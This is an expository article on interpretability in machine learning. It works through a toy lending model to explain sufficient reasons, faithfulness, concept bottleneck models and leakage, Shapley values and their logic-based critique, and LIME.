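# Features, parameters and rules as sources of interpretable information in machine learning models

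## What can be read from a trained model

A machine learning model is a function that takes in a description of a case, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a score, a class or the next word. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit past examples, so no programmer writes its behaviour by hand, and the people who use it may not know why it gives the outputs it does. Interpretability research tries to explain those outputs, and it has to start from whatever a person can read in the trained model.

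### Features, parameters and rules

In the simplest case the ingredients lie side by side. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write a linear model as

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₘxₘ

where the x's describe the case and the θ's belong to the model. Each x is an input feature, a quantity given to the model: an income, the brightness of a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word). Each θ is a parameter, a number that training fixes. In a linear model parameters go by the name of coefficients, in a neural network by the name of weights. A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output". Some models consist of rules, and it is sometimes possible to restate a model of another kind as rules.

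The word "feature" is harder to define for neural networks, because their inner layers compute further properties of the input, called learned features, such as whether a picture contains a car. Olah admits in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that a satisfying definition is hard to find. If every function of the input counted, "car or cat" would be as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong.

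Parameters and rules stay the same from one case to the next, but a network also computes numbers, called activations, for each input. In the transformer networks behind current language models, an attention pattern is a set of such numbers that determines how much each position in a text draws on the others. Olah compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. A parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so nobody can understand it without first knowing what those activations represent. Some models also store training cases, which can be read too. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, classify a patient by the most similar earlier patients.

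### One model in two forms

Suppose that a lender records three facts about each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: a late payment, high debt, long employment. The lender computes

score = 2 × late payment + 1 × high debt − 1 × long employment

and refuses the loan when the score is 2 or more. The features are the three facts. The parameters are the coefficients 2, 1 and −1, together with the threshold. The score itself is computed afresh for each applicant, and so it plays the part of an activation.

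The same lender could have worked from a list of rules, read from the top until one applies:

1. No late payment: accept.
2. Otherwise, high debt: refuse.
3. Otherwise, long employment: accept.
4. Otherwise: refuse.

Only eight kinds of applicant are possible, so a reader can check the equivalence completely.

| Late payment | High debt | Long employment | Score | Decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
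| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | accept | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | accept | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | accept | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | refuse | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse | 2 |

The formula shows the direction and size of each effect at a glance. A late payment counts for twice as much as high debt, and long employment exactly cancels high debt. The formula also shows how far an applicant is from the threshold. It is harder to see how these quantities combine into decisions. Without a late payment the score cannot rise above 1, so high debt alone is never enough to have an application rejected, though its positive coefficient could easily lead a reader to think it is. Debt changes the decision only for applicants with a late payment and long employment, whose score it raises from 1 to 2.

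The rule list shows this dependence clearly, since debt is considered only after a late payment, but it does not show magnitudes. The same rule can decide applicants who score 2 and applicants who score 3, so a lender who wanted to raise the threshold to 3 could not tell from the list who would newly be accepted. The order of the rules can also mislead readers into thinking that debt matters more than employment because it comes first. The list "no late payment: accept; otherwise short employment: refuse; otherwise low debt: accept; otherwise refuse" puts employment first and yields the same eight decisions. Readers also cannot interpret a rule in isolation. For example, "long employment: accept" applies only to applicants whom the first two rules have not already accepted or refused.

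### Sufficient reasons

A single decision can be explained by a sufficient reason, which depends on neither the coefficients nor the order of the rules. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were removed. For example, if an applicant has low debt and long employment, the score is at most 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the lender accepts whatever the payment record. Neither value is enough alone, because the lender refuses an applicant with low debt, a late payment and short employment, and also one with long employment, a late payment and high debt. Low debt and long employment together are therefore a sufficient reason for acceptance. A decision can have several sufficient reasons, and some may contain fewer values than others.

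*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) treats a classifier as a formula in propositional logic and defines a sufficient reason as a prime implicant of the decision that is true of the case. A prime implicant is a combination of conditions that guarantees the decision, but would not if any condition were removed. Other writers call a sufficient reason a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and some have a very large number. An applicant with no late payment, low debt and long employment has two sufficient reasons. The first is the clean payment record alone, and the second is low debt together with long employment. The rule list stops at the first and doesn't show the second.

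Darwiche and Hirth also call a characteristic necessary when it appears in every sufficient reason for a decision. The lender's refusals have only two possible sufficient reasons, a late payment with high debt or a late payment with short employment. So a late payment is necessary for every refusal, which was hard to see from the coefficients.

### How much of a model a person can follow

All this is easy with three features and eight cases. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examines what makes a model easy to understand, and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from it. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can state. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure.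 One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep learning.

A model can have one of these properties without another. If the lender renamed the three columns V1, V2 and V3, anyone could still compute the score, but nobody could tell what the coefficients referred to. Conversely, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) treats additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, as decomposable even when the whole model is too complex to compute by hand.

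Simulatability depends on a model's size, so Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* questions whether anyone can picture a linear model with even five features, and notes that people who try to understand a model usually look at its parts. What counts as understandable also depends on the reader, so Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) include the audience in their definition of explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

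Size should be measured separately for one prediction and for the whole model, because a person may want to follow either. A balanced decision tree with about a thousand leaves needs only ten comparisons for any single case, so one decision is easy to trace even though the whole tree is not. Guidotti and colleagues therefore count the conditions on one path for a prediction and all the rules for the model. An explanation of one prediction also does not carry over to the next. For example, the debt term contributes nothing for an applicant with low debt, though its coefficient is still 1.

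### Faithful and merely plausible accounts

A person can understand an explanation and still be misled by it. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Suppose that the lender refuses an applicant who has a late payment, high debt and short employment, and gives short employment as the reason. Had the applicant been in the same job for twenty years, the score would have been 2 instead of 3, and the lender would still have refused. Lipton warned that methods tuned to satisfy their audience may produce plausible falsehoods. He cited as a human precedent admissions decisions that were attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

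American consumer credit rules require explanations to be faithful. A creditor who refuses a loan must send a notice with the principal reasons, and according to the official interpretation of the rules, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the requirement partly to the aim of preventing discrimination. Creditors who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate, but only if they cannot substitute an innocent reason for the real one.

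Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the word "faithful" is incomplete on its own, because an explanation's accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and the form of an explanation often leaves its claim open. For example, the rule list has perfect fidelity (the share of inputs on which a description gives the same output as the model it describes). It describes exactly which applicants the lender refuses, but it is false as a description of the steps a computer takes to reach a refusal by adding up the score.

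### The model and the world

Even a faithful reading describes the model, and may not show what causes the outcome it predicts. The coefficient of −1 means that long employment lowers the lender's score, but it does not show that staying in a job makes anyone repay a loan. Lipton gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, whose models include debt ratio as a feature. A borrower can improve this ratio, and so the score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, without becoming any more able to repay. He also cites a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. The pattern was real, because such patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced it.

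Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation cannot establish that a model reaches its outputs in the way the world does. Checking accuracy means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison covers how the phenomenon itself is organised. Oh and Jin grant that accuracy is enough when prediction is the only goal, and that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided that external theory or experiment supports them.

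The argument seems right, and the lending model is a small example of it. The formula and the rule list agree on every applicant, so no record of refusals and repayments, however long, could be evidence for one over the other as a description of how people come to default.

### Three tests of a reading

One can test whether a reading is true of the model. The test must be one that the reading could fail, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. Some explanation methods fail such tests badly, producing the same output even after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, so that output does not describe what the model learned.

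Someone who has only the reading should be able to **predict the model's outputs on new cases**. The reading "the lender refuses everyone with a late payment" is right for seven of the eight kinds of applicant and wrong for the one with low debt and long employment. If such applicants are rare in the lender's files, a test on those files will barely show the error, so the choice of test cases matters a good deal.

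A predictor can also score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the predictors, since trials with people are expensive. The test cases were chosen so that the model under study had got half of them wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50 per cent. Language models that knew only the task and the class names still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. They were solving the task themselves and apparently making many of the same mistakes as the model under study. Explanations improved their scores only a little. When neutral labels replaced the class names, the best-scoring concept-based "explanation" merely named the predicted class, which revealed what the labels stood for.

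**Ablation** means removing or zeroing part of a model to see how its output changes. Setting the debt coefficient to zero changes one of the lender's eight decisions. If the late-payment coefficient is set to zero instead, the lender refuses nobody, as expected if late payment is necessary for refusal.

One can do the same to the input, but removing a feature and keeping only that feature are different tests. Shanklin and colleagues examine a standard measure of each kind for text classifiers and prove that the two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The lender's applicants show why. Suppose that an applicant has no late payment, low debt and long employment, and that the explanation of the acceptance is "no late payment". If that fact is kept and the others vary, the lender still accepts. If it is replaced with a late payment, the lender also accepts, because low debt and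 long employment are together a second sufficient reason. The results are reversed for "high debt" when an applicant with a late payment, high debt and long employment is refused. Without the high debt the lender would accept, but high debt alone could not have produced the refusal. An ablation that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that the removed part had no role.

**Editing a part** requires more of the reader, who must change the part and predict the effect beforehand. A reader who understands the lending model correctly will predict that raising the debt coefficient from 1 to 2 makes it refuse exactly one more group, applicants with high debt, short employment and no late payment. In a neural network, the reader can edit an activation. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind found a single learned feature for anger in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, that steered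 its text better than an earlier steering technique. Ablation can show that a part matters to the output, but correctly predicting the effect of an edit is evidence that the reader also understands what the part does.

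## Whether the input features mean anything to the reader

As the lender's renamed columns showed, coefficients are useless to a reader who does not know what they refer to. The same is true of rules. The rule "If V2 exceeds 0.4, refuse" may describe a model accurately, but a rejected applicant could not tell from it what to change. Lipton therefore does not count some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features as decomposable.

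Requiring meaningful inputs can favour neural networks over linear models. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. A doctor may therefore recognise the network's inputs but not the linear model's, even though the linear model has simpler arithmetic.

### What common transformations do to meaning

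Developers usually transform recorded data before giving it to a model, because many models accept only numbers and some train better when all features have a similar scale.

Standardising replaces a value with its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that a lender's applicants earn $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and that the model gives standardised income a coefficient of −0.8. An applicant who earns $75,000 has a standardised income of (75,000 − 50,000) / 20,000 = 1.25, which lowers the score by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation gives −0.00004 per dollar, so each extra $1,000 lowers the score by 0.04. This conversion loses no information, but the reader needs to know the standard deviation to make it. If another lender's applicants had incomes with a standard deviation of $10,000, the same coefficient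 would mean twice the effect per dollar.

One-hot coding turns a category into yes/no columns, one for each possible value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes a set of bird photographs in which wing colour becomes "has wing color red", "has wing color brown" and so on. Every column has a clear name, but the columns cannot vary independently. To see what would happen if "red" changed to yes, a reader must also change "brown" to no, and a coefficient on "red" means little without a colour to compare it with.

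Binning groups numbers into ranges, and where the boundaries fall affects how meaningful those ranges are to the reader. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, give the example of forest elevations. Ranges of equal width produce a bin from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, which has no particular meaning, while an ecologist would recognise "foothills" and "subalpine". Training can also show which distinctions within a feature matter. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, penalised a model for each bit of information it took from a feature. On bike-sharing data, the model still used the day of the week mainly to distinguish weekdays from weekends.

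Principal components are weighted sums of the original features, chosen to keep as much of the data's variation as possible in a few numbers. One forest patch in Zytek and colleagues' example has a first component of −1.965, which nobody could observe in a forest. If the model is linear, a reader who has the components' weights can convert its coefficients back to the original features. For example, a coefficient of 2 on the component 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings amounts to 1.2 on income and 1.6 on savings. Nonlinear models usually don't allow such a simple conversion.

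Hashing is worse, because it assigns each word or category to one of a fixed number of columns by a formula that ignores meaning. "Mortgage" and "giraffe" may share a column and therefore a coefficient. A reader can run a word list through the formula to find out which words collide, but cannot separate their effects.

An embedding represents a word, a category or a picture as a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model learned in training. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a reader. Rotating the whole set of embeddings and adjusting the next layer to compensate would change the numbers but not the model's outputs. The positions of embeddings relative to each other are more informative, and Lipton describes how researchers examine an embedding by listing a word's nearest neighbours.

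Pixels and tokens are close to the raw data but too small to mean much on their own. A pixel records the brightness at one point, which may be part of a wing in one photograph and part of the sky in the next. Tokens are easier to read, but they may be fragments of words, and even a whole word such as "bank" is ambiguous without context. Attribution methods can estimate how much each pixel or token contributed to a prediction, but the reader must still work out what the highlighted parts represent.

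### The form a model needs and the form a user needs

Zytek and colleagues claim that "ML models are only as interpretable as their features", based on their work with users in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. In the child welfare project, social workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and how much each feature contributed to it. The model was linear, and people had selected its more than 400 features by hand and described them in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features. Users had trouble with phrases such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and one expert could not see why missing birth dates for two parents would lower a child's risk.

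Better wording would prevent the stumbling. The expert, however, understood the birth-date feature and doubted how the model used it, which is the kind of scrutiny a readable feature should allow. The evidence comes from practical experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it mostly concerns tabular data, not images or text.

Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure. They propose a list of more specific properties instead.

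| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the target | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | Numbers instead of category names |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Normalised horsepower |
| Readable | Users know what its name refers to | "Age", but not "x12" |
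| Human-worded | Its wording is natural to users | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the target | Horsepower, but not parents' missing birth dates |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that users already have | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempts |
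| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the recorded signal |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not the vaguer "yearly miles travelled" |

"Simulatable" here describes a single feature, whereas Lipton's simulatability concerns the whole model.

A feature can suit the model and still be useless to a person. In the car example, the engineered feature x12 is predictive and in a form the model can use, but no user could say what it is. Users understand horsepower in its usual units, but the model can't use it in that form because it was trained on normalised values. Zytek and colleagues call the two forms the model-ready and the interpretable feature space. Developers who want to improve a model usually work with the model-ready form, while people who use the model to help them make decisions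 usually need the interpretable one. The best form also varies by profession. Security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, and clinicians found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals.

Developers can transform features back into a form users understand before showing them, but this can make an explanation less faithful to the model. Converting standardised income into dollars is harmless because the conversion is exact, but merging several features into one makes the explanation less faithful because the model used them separately. Zytek and colleagues warn that the developer of a model that predicts reoffending could hide the effect of race by merging it into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

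### Predicting through named concepts

Transforming back does not help with an X-ray, whose pixels never had useful individual meanings. A developer can instead make the model estimate meaningful quantities first and base its prediction on those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. Their training examples include labels for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur", as well as the final label. The model has two stages:

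ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The network g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ, and f turns those scores into the prediction ŷ. Developers can train g and f independently, sequentially or jointly. In joint training they minimise the error in the label plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ gives priority to the label.

Koh and colleagues trained models that first predict named concepts from an image and then make the final prediction from those concepts. They used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, and 112 attributes to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs. Training the two stages together gave slightly better results than an ordinary network on the X-rays, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it gave worse results, misclassifying 19.9 per cent of the photographs against 17.5 per cent for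 the ordinary network. Training the stages independently raised the bird error to 24.0 per cent.

A person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset rather than from people working with the model, so the benefit in a clinic could be smaller. One model, trained with λ set to only 0.01, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts.

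### Leakage

Such failures are typical of leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. Leakage is possible because a score is usually a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model scores "black wings" at 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for blackbirds. Both scores correctly mean yes, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. A person who confirms the black wings by entering 1 removes that difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

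Accuracy does not reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that were almost equally accurate on synthetic data, scoring 0.990 and 0.991 on the label and 0.993 and 0.995 on the concepts. They then gave both models the true value of every concept. One model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other fell short of that predictor by 30.1 percentage points.

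To measure leakage directly, they ask how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. For concept i the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ the predicted one. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label y. A second score, for interconcept leakage, compares how much information the concepts carry about each other. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is informative but does not replace the correction test.

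*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. A model that used only the concepts could not exceed that accuracy. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose another information-based measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data. They report that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

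A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores for four architectures, each from a single training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.0017. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so training doesn't push extra information into them. For the same reason, its concepts don't explain the prediction.

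### Incomplete lists of concepts

Leakage is hardest to avoid when the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Such a model can reduce its training error by encoding information about the spread in the score for a concept such as tumour grade. When the researchers removed concepts from their datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Weak concept supervision and a final stage too simple for the task also increased it.

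*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. The crow's 0.9 and the blackbird's 0.8 both become 1. The list of concepts then limits how accurate the model can be. When Parisini and colleagues shortened the list for the birds, a predictor given the true values of the remaining concepts reached 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the full list.

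Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a vector, which can hold much more information than a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which such models identified birds about as well when up to 90 per cent of the concepts were missing from training, so the identifications cannot have depended much on those concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. The paper also argues that an incomplete list prevents even a model without leakage from fully explaining its predictions. This seems too strong, because if every concept is a plain yes or no, the listed concepts completely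 determine such a model's prediction, even when they are a poor guide to the right answer.

His practical proposal is to train models to predict well once a person has corrected every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this for people who correct only some concepts, as most users would. Their bird models had 50 named concepts and a separate unnamed channel for other information. With the proposed training, correcting all 50 concepts was harmless on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the sampled orders of correction, the model's average error at some point exceeded its error with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that make predictions worse reduced this share to 51.4 per cent. The increases were small even without the penalty, and accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

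Verghese and colleagues suggest that f learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and unnamed information, including any mistakes. Correcting one score without changing the rest can then produce a combination that was absent from its training data.

### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling thousands of pictures with concepts is expensive, so some developers ask a language model to list the relevant concepts instead. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a shared embedding space, scores each picture by its similarity to each phrase, and f learns to predict the label from these scores. Parisini and colleagues expect leakage here too, because a score for "striped tail" comes from an embedding of the whole picture and may reflect much besides the tail. They recommend measuring the leakage on datasets that have human concept labels.

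The lists also seem incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests the pictures contain useful information that the concepts don't cover. The method requires concepts that people can put into words and a model that knows the field well enough to recognise them, so it can't be used for some specialised tasks.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises lists that language models write from class names alone, and uses no fixed list. Instead, a model describes each picture in ordinary sentences, and a classifier trained only on this text predicts the label. The paper reports competitive accuracy and claims that the design rules out leakage. A person can read everything the classifier receives. However, a caption could name the species, and a classifier that relied on the name would give the reader no reason for the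 identification.

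## Dividing a prediction among its input features

The lending model's coefficients help show how much each input feature mattered to a prediction, but often no comparable numbers are available. A company may keep its model secret and return only predictions, or the model may be a network with billions of weights. An attribution method instead runs the model on altered versions of a case and uses the outputs to assign each input feature a number as its share in the prediction.

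### Shapley values

The best-known way of calculating these shares comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In machine learning the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which is the model's average output when someone knows only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

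φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i follows the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly those features come before it.

Suppose an applicant has a late payment, low debt and long employment. The score is 1, so the lender accepts. If all eight profiles are equally likely, and a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, then v(S) is the refusal rate among the profiles that match the known facts.

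| Known facts about the applicant | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Late payment | 3/4 |
| Low debt | 1/4 |
| Long employment | 1/4 |
| Late payment, low debt | 1/2 |
| Late payment, long employment | 1/2 |
| Low debt, long employment | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

Learning of the late payment first raises the rate by 3/8. Learning of it second raises the rate by 1/4, and learning of it last changes nothing. The weights are 1/3 for coming first, 1/6 for following each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for coming last, which gives

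late payment: 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = +5/24

low debt: 1/3 × (−1/8) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1/2) = −7/24

Long employment also gets −7/24. The three values add up to −3/8, which is this applicant's value of 0 minus the average refusal rate of 3/8.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists this exact sum as one of four properties. The other three are that a feature which never changes v gets 0, features with identical contributions get equal shares, and a feature's share for the sum of two value functions is the sum of its shares for each. For a given v, only Shapley's formula has all four properties, but there are several ways to choose v.

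*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses an equivalent formula that splits the output into effects of single features and effects of combinations, then divides each combination's effect equally among its members. The late payment has an effect of +3/8 on its own. Its pairing with low debt, its pairing with long employment, and the combination of all three each have an effect of −1/8. The late payment therefore gets 3/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/24 = 5/24. Someone who sees only the 5/24 cannot tell how much of it came from interactions.

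An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. Three features form eight sets, but thirty form more than a billion. SHAP, a popular tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### The choice of background data

The features outside S need values before the model can run. The calculation above averaged over all eight profiles, but a developer could instead take the values from the lender's files or from a single reference applicant, often called a baseline. The same applicant's features would then receive different shares of the prediction.

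| Background | Late payment | Low debt | Long employment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles, equally likely | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −3/8 |
| One accepted applicant: no late payment, high debt, short employment | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| One refused applicant: late payment, high debt, short employment | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

Each row is correct for a different comparison. The late payment gets 0 in the last row because the reference applicant also has one, so it cannot explain why the lender treated the two people differently. The late payment has the largest share in the second row, although both applicants were accepted. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless its background is stated with it.

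When features are related, their shares can depend on how missing features are filled in. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes an interventional value function, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, from an observational one, which uses only values that are likely given the known ones. Suppose the lender's files also have a column for calls from debt collectors, which the model ignores, and the applicants who received calls are exactly those with a late payment. The interventional version gives the call a share of 0 and leaves the other shares unchanged. In the observational version, the call is as informative as the late payment, so each gets 13/96, or about 0.14.

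The interventional version seems better for finding out what the model uses, because it always gives 0 to a feature that the model ignores. But it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as an applicant with a late payment and no call. Enouen and Liu prefer the observational version because they think the alternatives put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

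### The logic-based critique

The late payment gets a share of +5/24 even though the only sufficient reason for this acceptance is low debt together with long employment, and the lender would also have accepted the applicant if their payment record had been clean. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no sufficient reason for it. They argue that Shapley values mislead people by assigning importance to such features.

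Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. For one input, the second, third and fourth features form the only sufficient reason, and each has a Shapley value of −0.1198. The first feature is irrelevant, but its value of 0.1719 is the largest in magnitude. They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no variables. In 99.67 per cent of these functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero value for at least one input, and in 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input.

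The problem looks less common when counted by input instead of by function. In the reported totals, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for about 10 per cent of inputs and outranks every other feature for about 0.16 per cent. Trained models are not a random selection of logical functions, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

A feature that determines the output can also get a Shapley value of 0. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model with three features that outputs 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1, whatever the others are. For one such input, the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the other two get −0.0625 and −0.25. The first feature gets 0 because its effects cancel. For example, fixing it alone lowers the average output from 13/16 to 1/2, but fixing it when the third feature is already fixed raises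 the average from 1/4 to 1/2.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two methods measure different things. Sufficient reasons identify what guarantees the decision, while a Shapley value averages how much learning a feature changes the expected prediction, across the different sets of features a person might already know. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant and then learns of the late payment should consider a refusal more likely, since the refusal rate rises from 3/8 to 3/4. The zero property still holds, because it applies only to features that never change v.

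*Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero importance score depends entirely on the value function. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain of three quantities in which the third makes the first redundant for predicting the target. The first still gets a positive Shapley value because it is informative when it is added before the others.

The reply justifies the formula but not the way people often read it. Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier researchers who said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a score of 0. An applicant who saw +5/24 beside "late payment" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that clearing it would have affected the decision.

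The critics now blame the value function instead of Shapley's formula. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the applicant above, low debt and long employment then get 1/2 each and the late payment gets 0, as the critics want.

Other researchers build scores directly from the sufficient reasons. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores each feature by the proportion of sufficient reasons that contain it. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) propose three other ways to combine the reasons, each of which is the only method that satisfies a particular set of desirable properties. Even scores based on logic can differ, as they do for the applicant whose clean record is enough for acceptance and whose low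 debt and long employment are together also enough. The proportion method scores all three facts at 1/2, while the corrected Shapley values are 2/3 for the clean record and 1/6 for each of the others.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their corrected scores with SHAP's on five types of model, using ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They ranked the features by each score for 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 of the digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings. Because the scores use different value functions, the low correlation shows only that the choice of function matters in practice, though they present it as conclusive evidence that SHAP is flawed. To save computing time, their tool tested whether a set of features guaranteed a prediction on only a sample of cases, so a set could pass the test and still fail on a case outside the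 sample.

### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the model with a simple one that imitates it near a single case. It needs the case, a way to alter it and access to the model's outputs. The method generates many altered copies z, records the model's output f(z) for each, and gives copies closer to the original a larger weight π(z). It then finds the linear model g that minimises

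Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

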